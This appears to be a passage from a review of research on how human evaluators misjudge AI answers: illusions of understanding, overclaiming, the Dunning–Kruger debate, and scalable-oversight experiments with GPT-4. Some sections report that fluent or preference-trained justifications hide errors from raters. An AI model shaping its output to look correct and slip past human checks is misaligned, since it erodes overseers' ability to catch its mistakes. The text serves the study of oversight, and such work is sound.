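Evaluators often have to judge explanations, and a general sense of understanding is another cue that misleads them. Rozenblit and Keil tested this sense in 2002 with everyday objects. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they taught participants a seven-point scale using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal account of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Across several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was larger for mechanisms than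 for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

The difference between mechanisms and facts makes sense. Someone who tries and fails to name a capital city notices the gap at once, but people can mistake knowing how to use a zip for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* proposes this confusion as one source of the illusion. An evaluator reading an AI's explanation is in a similar position. Following each sentence feels like understanding the matter, and the evaluator can approve the answer without having to explain anything. Having to explain is what led Rozenblit and Keil's participants to lower their ratings of their own understanding.

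A little relevant material can also raise confidence far more than it raises ability. *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence* reports that people who watched a three-minute video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could do it themselves.

People sometimes claim to know things that do not exist. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning studied this habit, called overclaiming, in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015). In one experiment, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Three of the terms, "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit", were made up, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more knowledge of the made-up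 terms they claimed, regardless of how much they actually knew.

Participants who overclaimed were probably not just showing off. Warning participants that some terms were fictitious made them more cautious overall, but those who felt more expert still overclaimed more. The researchers also induced this feeling by giving some participants an easy quiz about American geography. These participants came away thinking they knew the subject well, and then claimed more familiarity with nonexistent places than people who had taken a hard quiz or none. *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* (Fradera, 2015) describes the researchers' proposed mechanism, in which someone who knows real words like "metabolic" finds "meta-toxin" familiar and, if they feel at home in biology, mistakes that familiarity for a memory of the term.

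Fradera's title goes too far, because overclaiming was predicted by how expert people felt. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) found that real expertise made people less likely to overclaim, while self-perceived expertise made them more likely to. A company that recruits evaluators by asking what they are good at is therefore selecting partly for self-perceived expertise. A short test of knowledge would be safer, though an easy one might increase overclaiming, as the geography quiz did. These results may not transfer directly to paid evaluation, because ticking "I've heard of it" on a questionnaire has no consequences, and *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* found only a medium-sized correlation between overclaiming and confidence.

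### The hard–easy effect

If people infer confidence from cues like these, their confidence should fall too little when questions get harder, since a hard question can feel as easy as any other. This is what researchers usually find. People are overconfident on difficult tests and slightly underconfident on very easy ones, a pattern known as the hard–easy effect. In Koriat's table, accuracy drops by 58 points between the first row and the last, while confidence drops by only 9. Confidence is even a little higher on the questions that most students got wrong than on those where they were divided.

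Part of the effect is statistical, however. An evaluator who always reports 75% confidence and is right 75% of the time in the long run will, by luck alone, judge 12 answers correctly in some batches of twenty and 18 in others. If a researcher then labels the first kind of batch "hard" and the second "easy", the evaluator will look overconfident by 15 percentage points on the hard batches and underconfident by 15 on the easy ones.

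Dorst (2020), in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, builds on this to argue that perfectly rational people would show the effect too. Dorst simulates a judge who can see exactly how biased each coin is and reports that bias as her confidence that it will land heads. Her average confidence was 75% on tests where 75% of the coins landed heads, 72.7% where 60% did, and 77% where 90% did. Her confidence varied less than the results because she could adjust for how biased the coins were but not for luck in how they landed.

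Dorst admits that luck on that scale is rare. Only about 0.06% of the simulated tests had as few as 60% heads, whereas several dozen people who took Dorst's informal quiz got 44% of the answers right with 64% average confidence. So Dorst adds two more realistic sources of difficulty. In some subjects, people's evidence happens to be misleading. And test writers pick questions with surprising answers, as Dorst did by discarding questions on which a first guess was correct. With either addition, rational judges show a hard–easy effect much like the one in real data.

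Experiments have not settled how much of the effect this explains. Some researchers who drew their questions at random from a subject found that the effect shrank or disappeared, while others found that it persisted. Dorst also disputes only the inference from overconfidence to irrationality. A company that uses evaluators has the same problem whether or not their overconfidence is irrational. Evaluators who reason correctly from misleading evidence will still confidently approve wrong answers, and the company cannot discard those cases as trick questions.

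### When an AI wrote the text

Cues like fluency work because they usually go along with knowledge. A person who can write four clear paragraphs on tenancy deposits, citing the right statute, has normally studied the subject. A language model can write four clear paragraphs whether or not its answer is correct, so their clarity is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. An invented statute with a plausible name is similar to the fictitious finance terms, and readers who feel they know the subject may be more likely to think it sounds familiar.

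An AI's explanation also removes the effort that might have made the reader hesitate. Koriat's participants lost confidence because a fourth reason was hard to find, but a chatbot supplies four reasons at once. And if most of a reader's seven thoughts come from the same reply, those thoughts will tend to agree, because a reply written to support one answer seldom includes reasons for the other. Koriat's model was not tested on such cases, but if it applies, the reader will be very confident, and that confidence will have little to do with whether the reply is correct. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests a related danger, that people feel they already know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

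Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, watched evaluators rate the answers of several anonymised chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators often conflated criteria that the rating forms listed separately, such as correctness, relevance and groundedness. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted wrong answers that were well formed. But the researchers changed both the tasks and the forms between rounds, so density may not be the only reason.

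An earlier paper, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), varied how assertive a model's tone was and found that this distorted how many factual errors annotators reported. The models it used are long out of date, but later studies took up the doubts it raised about human ratings.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compares models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read the answers and explanations, and calls the difference the calibration gap. People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, the gap narrowed and people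 became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Higher confidence would do no harm if explanations also helped people to spot mistakes. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of whether they do, called error verifiability. Raters judge each answer first on its own and then with the model's justification. The answers fall into four groups, according to whether they are right and whether the first verdict accepted them. The score, v_bal, is the share of second verdicts that are correct in each group, averaged over the four groups with equal weight. Equal weighting matters because a rater who accepts every answer from a model that is 90% accurate will be right 90% of the time but score only 0.5 on v_bal, the same as guessing.

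In a small study, 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. With 152 verdicts in each condition, the difference is about four verdicts, which could easily be chance. Still, seeing a full written solution brought no visible benefit, even though the students had passed a mathematics test to take part.

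Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters in the larger experiments. These raters agreed only moderately with the students (about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the results are indirect evidence about people. Across seven models from 2024 and 2025, the more accurate ones tended to score lower on v_bal, mainly because raters missed more of these models' wrong answers. Training on preferences seemed to contribute. Raters who saw the justifications from one small model, Tulu 3.1, caught 72% of the grade-school arithmetic errors that the first verdict had missed. After the model had a round of training on preference comparisons, raters caught 60%.

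Zhu and colleagues suggest that such training makes all answers more fluent and so removes signs that something is wrong. Another possible explanation is that a better model no longer makes the obvious mistakes, so the ones that remain are harder to catch however they are written. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to show raters equally subtle errors in more and less polished prose.

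In one test that comes fairly close to that, they had a model rewrite justifications without changing the answers. A more professional style, numbered steps and simpler language each lowered v_bal on the arithmetic problems for all three models they tried, and simpler language lowered it most. The effects on harder mathematics and factual questions were small and mixed. Making a justification easier to read therefore does not reliably help people check it.

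Rewording the answers that the model was least sure of to sound uncertain also helped little. The gains were typically below 0.02, and hedging every answer did about as well. This seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' result, but they asked people how confident they were, while Zhu and colleagues asked language models for a yes or no, which can stay the same while confidence shifts. Rewording by confidence also depends on how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and Zhu and colleagues found that it often did so poorly.

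New information did raise v_bal. For mathematics, comparing the solution with other attempts at the same problem and writing any disagreements into the text raised it by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, having a stronger model check each claim and mark the false ones raised it by 0.03 to 0.09. The second method needs a checker that can already identify the false claims, and such a checker may not exist for the questions evaluators are least able to judge.

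## Does lacking a skill hide the lack of it? The Dunning–Kruger dispute

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that unskilled people carry a "dual burden": they make more mistakes, and their lack of skill keeps them from recognising those mistakes. In grammar, for example, a writer needs the same rules to spot a faulty sentence as to avoid writing one.

If people who rate AI outputs can't tell when they lack the skill to judge them, the evaluators who approve the most wrong answers are also the least likely to ask for help. Psychologists have argued for more than 25 years about whether lacking a skill hides the lack of it. Most accept that low scorers overestimate themselves, but they disagree about whether this reveals a defect in self-knowledge or results only from comparing a rough guess with an imperfect test.

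### What Kruger and Dunning found

The participants, all students at Cornell University, took a test and then placed themselves on a percentile scale where 50 meant exactly average. In the humour test they rated 30 jokes, and Kruger and Dunning scored the students by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The table shows the quarter of students with the lowest scores on each test.

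| Test | Students tested | Actual percentile | Where they placed their ability | Where they placed their test score | Right answers, guessed and actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12 | 58 | not asked | not asked |
| Logic (20 questions) | 45 | 12 | 68 | 62 | 14.2 and 9.6 |
| Grammar (20 questions) | 84 | 10 | 67 | 61 | 12.9 and 9.2 |
| Card puzzles (10 questions) | 140 | 13 | 55 | 53 | 5.5 and 0.3 |

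Over the four studies, the bottom students were at the 12th percentile on average but placed their ability at the 62nd. The top students placed themselves too low. In the grammar study, the top quarter scored at the 89th percentile and guessed the 70th, although they knew almost exactly how many questions they had got right (16.9 guessed, 16.4 actual). Kruger and Dunning concluded that the top students had overestimated their peers, whereas the bottom students had misjudged their own ability.

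In one follow-up, students did something close to an evaluator's job. Some weeks after the grammar test, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter returned to grade five other students' tests. The correlation between their grades and the true scores was 0.37 for the bottom group and 0.66 for the top group. On a 20-question test, the bottom group's grades were off by about 3.5 questions and the top group's by 1.8. After seeing how others had done, the top students raised their estimates of their own rank, but the bottom students didn't lower theirs, even though they had seen better work than their own. Anyone who grades without an answer key has to grade against their own answers, so a student who believes a wrong grammar rule will mark a correct sentence as a mistake and see no reason to doubt the rule.

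Kruger and Dunning considered the card puzzles their best test of the theory. Each puzzle shows four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and a rule, such as that every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The task is to choose the cards you need to turn over to check the rule. The answer here is A and 4, but many people choose A and 7. After the test, half the students spent ten minutes learning how to solve such puzzles, while the others did something unrelated. Everyone then marked each of their own answers as right or wrong.

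Among the lowest scorers, the trained students could now judge correctly whether their answers were right or wrong in 9.3 of ten cases on average, compared with 3.5 for the untrained students. The trained students' estimate of how many they had got right fell from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students' estimate rose from 5.8 to 6.3. The training that made these students competent also showed them that they had lacked the skill before.

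The result is striking, but it provides little evidence about metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to distinguish one's right answers from one's wrong ones. The lowest scorers had hardly any right answers to distinguish, and the top quarter had no wrong ones. A student whose ten answers were all wrong could get a perfect mark for self-monitoring by calling everything wrong. The trained students clearly learned that their method had failed throughout. This was valuable and corrected their overconfidence, but it doesn't show whether they had been unusually bad at monitoring themselves before.

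### One line that fits everyone

Suppose that skill makes no difference to self-knowledge, and that everybody places themselves by the same rule:

self-placement = 65 + 0.1 × (true percentile − 50)

The bottom quarter, whose average true percentile is 12.5, then places itself near 61, and the top quarter, at 87.5, places itself near 69. These figures are very close to the real ones, since the two groups placed their test scores at 61 and 70 in the grammar study and at 62 and 68 in the first logic study. But nobody in the example has a special deficit, because everyone's guess rises by one point for every ten points of true percentile.

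Kruger and Dunning had foreseen part of this objection. People's guesses about their rank are imperfectly correlated with their performance, so people with extreme scores tend to make less extreme guesses. This is called regression to the mean. Kruger and Dunning answered that regression alone would make the top students as wrong as the bottom ones, but the bottom students were much further off. That is correct if guesses follow a rule centred on 50, which gives errors of 34 points at both ends. But people also tend to think they are better than average. If this raises every guess by 15 points, the bottom students overestimate themselves by 49 points and the top students underestimate themselves by 19.

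Joachim Krueger (not Justin Kruger) and Ross Mueller made this case in *Unskilled, unaware, or both* (2002). In their own replication, the errors of the lowest and highest scorers became symmetrical once they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average effect. They also tested several variables as possible explanations for the link between low skill and overestimation, and none explained it.

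The slope of the line varies between tasks, evidently because people have a better idea of their rank on some than on others. On the card puzzles, the bottom quarter placed its score at 53 and the top quarter at 79, which implies a slope of about a third rather than 0.1. The height of the line can also change. If 35 replaces 65 in the rule, the bottom quarter places itself at 31 and the top quarter at 39, and the best performers are the furthest off.

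Burson, Larrick and Klayman produced this reversal in experiments published in 2006, using trivia and word games designed to seem easy or hard. People's guesses about their rank followed how hard the task seemed much more than how well they had done. When the task seemed hard, everybody guessed low, and the worst performers looked accurate. Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, including Dunning and Kruger, replied in *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008) that the 1999 tests were far from easy, since students got only 49% to 66% of the answers right on average. But Burson and colleagues' explanation depends on how hard a test seems, and the card puzzles seemed easier than they were, since students believed they had solved 6.6 of the ten on average but had solved only 4.9.

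Apparent difficulty also can't fully explain the overestimates, because it concerns how people compare themselves with others, and the lowest scorers were wrong even about how many answers they got right. Ehrlinger and colleagues recalculated people's self-placements in four datasets. If the bottom quarter had known their own scores, they would have placed their performance at about the 28th percentile instead of the 58th. If they had known the average score instead, they would have placed themselves slightly higher, at the 63rd. This locates the error in what low scorers believe about themselves, but it doesn't show that they have worse insight. When guesses rise only slightly with actual scores, low scorers overestimate their counts as well as their ranks. For example, if everyone guesses about 13 out of 20, those who scored 9 will guess 4 too high.

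Magnus and Peresetsky (2021), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, needed even less to reproduce the pattern. They note that a student who usually scores 97 out of 100 has little room to guess too high and a lot of room to guess too low, while a very weak student is in the opposite position. They fitted a model with random errors and limits at 0 and 100 to the exam predictions of 665 students in Moscow, and got a curve very like the familiar one. Based on this fit, they call the effect a statistical artefact. The limits must play some part in guesses about percentile rank, because the bottom quarter is always near the floor. But the limits can hardly explain the grammar students' guesses about their own scores, because those students got 9.2 out of 20, nearly the middle of the scale, and could have guessed too low almost as easily as too high.

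### Bad luck and careless answers

A further problem is that test scores depend partly on luck. Just as a batch of questions can look hard because an evaluator was unlucky, an unlucky student can land in the bottom group and look overconfident, while a lucky one can land in the top group and look underconfident. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* calls this "double dipping", because the researcher uses the same score to rank people and to judge how accurately they assessed themselves.

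Ehrlinger and colleagues tried to correct for luck. They asked 124 students to estimate their results in a psychology exam, then used a second exam five weeks later to see how stable the scores were. The correlation between the two exams was about 0.5. Dividing the slope of the line relating estimates to scores by this figure estimates what the slope would be if exams measured ability perfectly. The correction took only about 5 points off the bottom quarter's overestimate of 49 percentile points. In raw marks, the overestimate fell from 8.4 to 7.2 out of 40.

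So bad luck in the exam explains a small part of the effect, but correcting for it doesn't help us distinguish the dual-burden account from the single line. In the example above, the correction would double the slope from 0.1 to 0.2 and lower the bottom quarter's guess from 61 to 57.5. Low scorers would still greatly overestimate their rank, and everybody would still have the same insight.

According to the University of Bath, more recent work reaches the opposite conclusion, that more able people tend to be more overconfident. *Talking the Talk, Not Walking the Walk*, by Chris Dawson and David de Meza, found this after allowing for randomness in both people's scores and their predictions, using data on thousands of people from large replications. Dawson and de Meza suggest that people sometimes act confident to signal abilities that others can't see, and that able people have the most to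 gain from this.

Their result conflicts with Ehrlinger and colleagues' exam, where the correction removed nearly all of the top students' underestimate but left the bottom students far too optimistic. Their result rests on much more data, though any such correction depends on assumptions about how luck affects the scores and the guesses. If the choice of statistical method can reverse the ranking of who is most overconfident, overconfidence is a poor way for a company to identify its least competent evaluators.

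Another possibility is that low scorers know how badly they did but prefer not to say so. Ehrlinger and colleagues offered students up to $100 for accurately estimating how many of 20 logic questions they had got right, and showed them the banknotes. Nobody won the $100, and the offer made no detectable difference to the accuracy of their estimates. In another experiment, competitors at a shooting contest took a test on gun safety and could double their $5 payment if their confidence matched their results. The incentive did not improve their accuracy, and if anything the poorest performers became more overconfident. Telling students that a professor would interview them about their answers did not help either. Each experiment had only 42 to 57 people, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the results fit the view that low scorers don't know how badly they did.

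Some low scorers may not be trying at all. In *Unskilled but Aware of It*, Nuhfer and Fleisher (2026) compared 11,229 scores on a science literacy test with participants' ratings of themselves afterwards. The test had no consequences for participants. They also simulated 11,229 people answering at random, to see what results inattentive participants would produce. At least 90% of the real participants seemed to be answering sincerely, and these participants overestimated and underestimated themselves about equally often, by modest amounts. Random guessers could account for nearly all of the gross overestimates.

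This seriously complicates studies of paid raters, who may also click through a dull task. A rater who has stopped reading and one who is unaware of a gap in their knowledge can both make many errors with high confidence, but they need different remedies. Carelessness probably does not explain the whole effect, however. The students Ehrlinger and colleagues studied at a debating tournament had chosen to compete, and the lowest quarter still thought they had won 59% of their debates when they had won 22%.

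### Looking for worse insight

To show that low scorers have less insight than others, researchers need to find a pattern that a single straight line relating self-assessment to ability for everyone cannot produce. Low scorers' guesses might be more scattered around the line, or the line might bend, so that self-assessment hardly follows ability at the low end but follows it more closely at the high end.

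Gignac and Zajenkowski looked for both in 2020, in a sample from the general community, and, according to Magnus and Peresetsky, found much less evidence for the effect than Kruger and Dunning had. Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, applied the same approach to a nationally representative group of people born in Britain and found the effect. They measured ability with 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, so one unlucky exam would matter little. They measured self-assessment with questions about school performance and being clever, asked at ages 10 and 16. Males tended to overestimate themselves and females to underestimate themselves, but the effect did not differ by gender. The study is good evidence that the pattern can appear even when ability is measured carefully. But how clever a teenager feels is very different from whether an adult can tell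 that a particular answer is wrong.

In *Unskilled and unaware*, Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024) asked 653 students in the United Arab Emirates to guess their score after an exam and rate their confidence in the guess from 1 to 5. The bottom quarter scored 47 out of 100 and guessed 71. They were less confident in their guesses than the top quarter (3.2 against 3.9), which suggests some awareness. But within the bottom quarter, students whose guesses were further off were more confident in them, while in the top quarter such students were less confident. Coutinho and colleagues take this as support for the view that awareness of what one knows depends partly on how much one knows.

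The reversal has a simpler explanation, which their own data support. In every quarter, students who guessed a higher score were also more confident in the guess. A higher guess is usually less accurate for someone who did badly, but more accurate for someone who did very well and would tend to guess a little low. The same optimism would therefore produce opposite patterns in the two groups even if they had equal insight.

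Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, made the most systematic attempt to separate the explanations. They imagine a test-taker who sensibly estimates their score by combining an earlier belief about their ability with an impression of whether they got each question right. Even if every impression is correct, the earlier belief pulls the estimate towards the middle, so low scorers guess somewhat too high and high scorers somewhat too low. This is a kind of regression to the mean that happens in the test-taker's reasoning, not in the researcher's analysis.

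The impressions may also be wrong. Jansen and colleagues use ε for the probability that a person is mistaken about whether they solved a problem. If p is the probability of solving it, then

P(person believes they solved it) = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

Here p depends on the gap between ability and difficulty, through the same S-shaped curve that reward models use to turn a gap between scores into a preference (with an adjustment for lucky guesses in multiple-choice tests). With ε at 0.5, the impression is a coin toss. With ε at 0.4, a student who solves 80% of the problems has the impression of success on 56% of them, and a student who solves 20% has it on 44%. Because these impressions differ so little, both students have good reason to rely on their prior beliefs about themselves. In the model, a high ε therefore flattens the line, and an optimistic prior belief raises it.

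Jansen and colleagues compared two versions. In one, ε is the same for everyone. In the other, which represents the dual burden, ε falls as the score rises:

ε = ε₀ − α × (share of questions answered correctly)

The two versions make almost the same predictions when the sample is divided into quarters. They differ mainly for people with extreme scores, who are rare, so the researchers repeated the grammar and logic studies online with many more people. They collected nearly 4,000 responses for each study and analysed 3,515 for grammar and 3,543 for logic. On average, participants got about half of the 20 questions right and overestimated their scores by 2.3 on grammar and 1.4 on logic.

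In both studies, the version in which ε depends on the score fitted better, by a margin that chance would almost never produce. This supports Kruger and Dunning, because the single line cannot explain it. The result was much the same when the researchers put back the participants they had excluded for failing an instruction check or finishing too fast, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation.

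The difference between low and high scorers was small, however. In the best-fitting model for grammar, someone with 5 right answers out of 20 misjudges whether they solved a problem 42.5% of the time, and someone with 15 right answers does so 37.5% of the time. For logic, the figures are about 46% and 39%. Letting this error rate, ε, vary with score reduced the model's squared error by only 1% to 2%. According to these estimates, almost everybody was bad at recognising their errors, and the least skilled were slightly worse. The estimates are also indirect, because Jansen and colleagues inferred ε from people's guesses about their total scores and did not ask them which answers they thought were wrong. Their data show most directly that low scorers' guesses respond less to how they actually did, and they note that other assumptions, such as a more firmly held belief about one's ability, can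 produce the same pattern.

### Less information, ordinary monitoring

Asking for confidence in each answer avoids that problem. *Skill and self-knowledge* reports an experiment that did this with a test in which people work out the missing piece of a visual pattern. The researchers submitted their plan for peer review before they collected the data. As mentioned earlier, metacognitive sensitivity rose with performance, but efficiency, which corrects for performance, did not. Poor performers were also less confident than good ones. The researchers traced the familiar overestimation among the lowest scorers overwhelmingly to the performance scores and not to any of these metacognitive measures. They regard the dual-burden account as refuted.

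This finding fits fairly well with that of Jansen and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. Jansen and colleagues' ε measures how often people are wrong about their own answers, without adjusting for how hard the test was for them. That makes it closer to sensitivity than to efficiency, and *Skill and self-knowledge* also found lower sensitivity in poor performers. The paper rejects only the further idea that poor performers make worse use of the information they have. *Are the unskilled really that unaware*, by Krajc and Ortmann, had already made a similar proposal in response to Ehrlinger and colleagues, that the unskilled face a harder inference problem and need not be biased in how they solve it.

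The distinction matters less to someone relying on an evaluator's verdicts than to a psychologist. Suppose two evaluators monitor themselves ideally in the sense of signal detection theory, so both have a metacognitive efficiency of 1, but the skilled one has a d′ of 2 and the weak one a d′ of 0.5. Both put the threshold for approval at the midpoint, and both say "sure" when their impression of an output is at least one unit from it.

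| | Skilled evaluator | Weak evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that are right | 84% | 60% |
| Right verdicts marked "sure" | 59% | 38% |
| Wrong verdicts marked "sure" | 14% | 26% |
| All verdicts marked "sure" | 52% | 33% |
| "Sure" verdicts that are wrong | 4% | 32% |

The weak evaluator is sure less often, like the poor performers in *Skill and self-knowledge*, and their reported confidence keeps all the information in their impressions. Nearly a third of their confident verdicts are still wrong, because a strong impression means much less when d′ is low. A weak evaluator who knew this could say "68%" instead of "sure" and be well calibrated, but would still have little idea which verdicts were wrong. They could be as reliable when sure as the skilled evaluator only if they almost never said "sure".

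Nothing in the table guarantees that a real evaluator would know how weak they are, and an evaluator who is less confident than an expert may still be too confident. In *Unskilled and optimistic*, Simons studied card players who had a fairly accurate idea of their skill relative to others but still predicted better results than they achieved.

Kruger and Dunning were right that people with less skill have less information about which of their judgments are wrong, but the evidence for a second, separate defect in self-monitoring is weak. A company might be able to repair such a defect with a general lesson in humility. If its poor evaluators instead lack knowledge of the subject, that lesson can lower their confidence, but only learning the subject will help them find their errors, as it did for the students who learned to solve the card puzzles.

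Kruger and Dunning also say that people overestimate themselves only where they know enough to think they can produce an answer. Most people know they cannot translate a Slovenian proverb, because nothing comes to mind when they try. An evaluator of AI outputs seldom has that experience, because the translation is already on the screen in good English and the evaluator only has to say whether it looks right.

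## People judging AI answers outside their own knowledge

Some of the questions that Recchia and colleagues gave their 106 freelancers concerned Lojban, an invented language with very few speakers. These questions asked which of two Lojban sentences better translated an English one. In one published example, the English is "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two translations differ in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4's reply broke the sentence down, defined *klaku* as crying and *krixa* as screaming, and chose the translation with *klaku*. Someone who knows no Lojban can follow every step of this explanation without knowing whether the definitions are correct.

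Each participant answered 48 questions over several weeks, on Lojban, surgery, contract law and the law of evidence. Every question had two possible answers. Participants first stated how likely each was to be correct, then read GPT-4's answer and revised their probabilities. They knew the system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched the question online for twenty minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability. For this research, half of the participants also had six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

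GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, or 75%. Participants answered 73% correctly with the research questions and 74% without them. They would have scored slightly higher, and saved sixteen hours, by accepting every GPT-4 answer without reading it. Participants rejected some of GPT-4's answers, but because their scores were so close to its own, they must have overturned about as many right answers as wrong ones.

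Participants' research helped somewhat, since they moved more strongly towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong, but they moved towards it in both cases. After spending twenty minutes checking an incorrect answer, they were on average more confident in it than before they started. Laziness doesn't obviously explain this, because Recchia and colleagues found the same increase among the 39 participants who earned an extra $15 for each question they got right.

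The research questions may have made things worse for some people. In the first wave of 67 participants, those given the questions scored 72%, against 74% for the rest, though the difference disappeared in the second wave. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions GPT-4 had written about its twelve wrong answers would point a layperson in a useful direction. One participant planned to doubt the answer if any of the six checks failed, but all six would pass if the answer had a single wrong step and none of them tested it.

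### When finding nothing wrong counts as evidence

Another participant read up on a medical condition, found "no information which specifically disputed the answer", and thought afterwards that 100% confidence would have been justified. The answer was wrong. Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but how much depends on how likely the search was to turn up a mistake if there was one. Call that probability s, and suppose for simplicity that research never makes a right answer look wrong. For an AI that is right 75% of the time,

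P(answer is right, given that the search found nothing) = 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × (1 − s))

A lawyer who is 75% confident in a legal answer, and who would spot nine out of ten mistakes in it, can raise that confidence to 97% after finding none. Someone who would spot half of them should go up to 86%, and someone who would spot one in ten should stop at 77%. All three look and find nothing, so they can't learn from the result what share of mistakes they would have spotted. They need to know that share, s, to decide how much more confident to be, and a person's s for a given kind of answer is very close to what evaluative competence means.

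Even an ideal reasoner would become more confident in wrong answers whose mistakes the search missed, but its average confidence across all wrong answers would fall. If s is 0.5, confidence drops from 75% to zero for half the wrong answers and rises to 86% for the other half, for an average of 43%. If s is only 0.1, the average is 69%, still below the initial 75%. Recchia and colleagues found an increase in average confidence, so their participants seem to have treated their research as more revealing than it was. With only twelve wrong answers, the web may also have been unusually misleading about those questions.

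Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports an existing belief. They suggest that participants became more confident in the final answer whenever they found support for any claim leading to it. The calculation shows that a person could make the same error without favouring either side, by overestimating their ability to find mistakes, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

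Results from a small extra group suggest what people may lose by seeing the AI's answer first. Recchia and colleagues had ten people research the same questions without any AI answer, and they also got 73% right. If such a person's errors were independent of GPT-4's, the two would agree on 62% of the questions, and 89% of their shared answers would be right. Where they disagreed, GPT-4 would be right only 53% of the time. Comparing the two sets of answers would therefore show where most of the errors were, though it wouldn't improve accuracy, because a company would still do best to follow GPT-4 in every case. Real errors surely overlap, so the actual benefit would be smaller. People who read the AI's answer and then look for support give up much of this benefit, because their verdict is no longer independent of the AI's.

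### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), an influential earlier experiment, found that people working with an AI assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. It used tasks on which the model was better than ordinary people but worse than experts, so that the experts' answers could show whether ordinary people had managed to supervise it. One task, MMLU, consisted of exam questions from school to professional level. The other, QuALITY, asked about a story of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. Participants could chat freely with the assistant before choosing one of four answers and one of five confidence levels from 25% to 100%.

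| | MMLU, alone | MMLU, with AI | QuALITY, alone | QuALITY, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 57% | 75% | 49% | 77% |
| Average confidence | 54% | 80% | 38% | 75% |
| Calibration error (points) | 6 | 12 | 17 | 7 |

The AI alone scored at best 66% on MMLU and 67% on QuALITY. AI help raised people's confidence more than their accuracy, with a gap of about eight points on MMLU and nine on QuALITY. This improved calibration on QuALITY, because people working alone had been underconfident. On MMLU their confidence had been about right, so the increase made them overconfident and doubled the calibration error. Even the MMLU answers with the highest certainty in the participants' confidence-weighted vote were right only 81% of the time.

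These figures come from four people per task. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which evaluators of real AI outputs usually don't. Even so, the participants' accuracy hardly improved from the first half of the work to the second. Bowman and colleagues warned that participants sometimes accepted false claims because the claims sounded plausible.

Participants thought that cross-examining the assistant had helped, such as by asking about each option separately. Recchia and colleagues found little sign of this in the MMLU transcripts. Participants took an average of 4.5 turns in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one, and they did best when they did not consult the assistant at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise went along with the assistant. The transcripts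 don't prove this, because hard questions would produce both longer conversations and more mistakes. On QuALITY, where nobody could know the answer beforehand, conversation length made no difference.

A rough calculation shows how far such a strategy could go. Suppose a participant knows the answer to some MMLU questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. To get 57% right alone, they must know about 43%. If they answer those themselves and accept the model's answer on the other 57%, where it is right 57% of the time, they will get

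0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

which is what Bowman and colleagues observed. The close match is partly luck, since questions that people find easy are probably easier for the model too. Still, the whole improvement could have come from people who never judged a single one of the model's answers.

The strategy requires participants to recognise which questions they can answer, and the result suggests that they were fairly good at this. But a person can know that they have never heard of a legal doctrine and still be wrong about whether they could spot a mistake in someone's explanation of it. We can learn little from Bowman and colleagues' accuracy figures about how well participants judged their own ability to spot such mistakes.

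The benefit also shrinks as models improve. If a person knows a share k of the answers and the model is right on a share m, the strategy beats the model by k × (1 − m). That is 18 points with the figures above and 2 points with a model that is right 95% of the time. The benefit is zero if the model correctly answers every question the person can answer.

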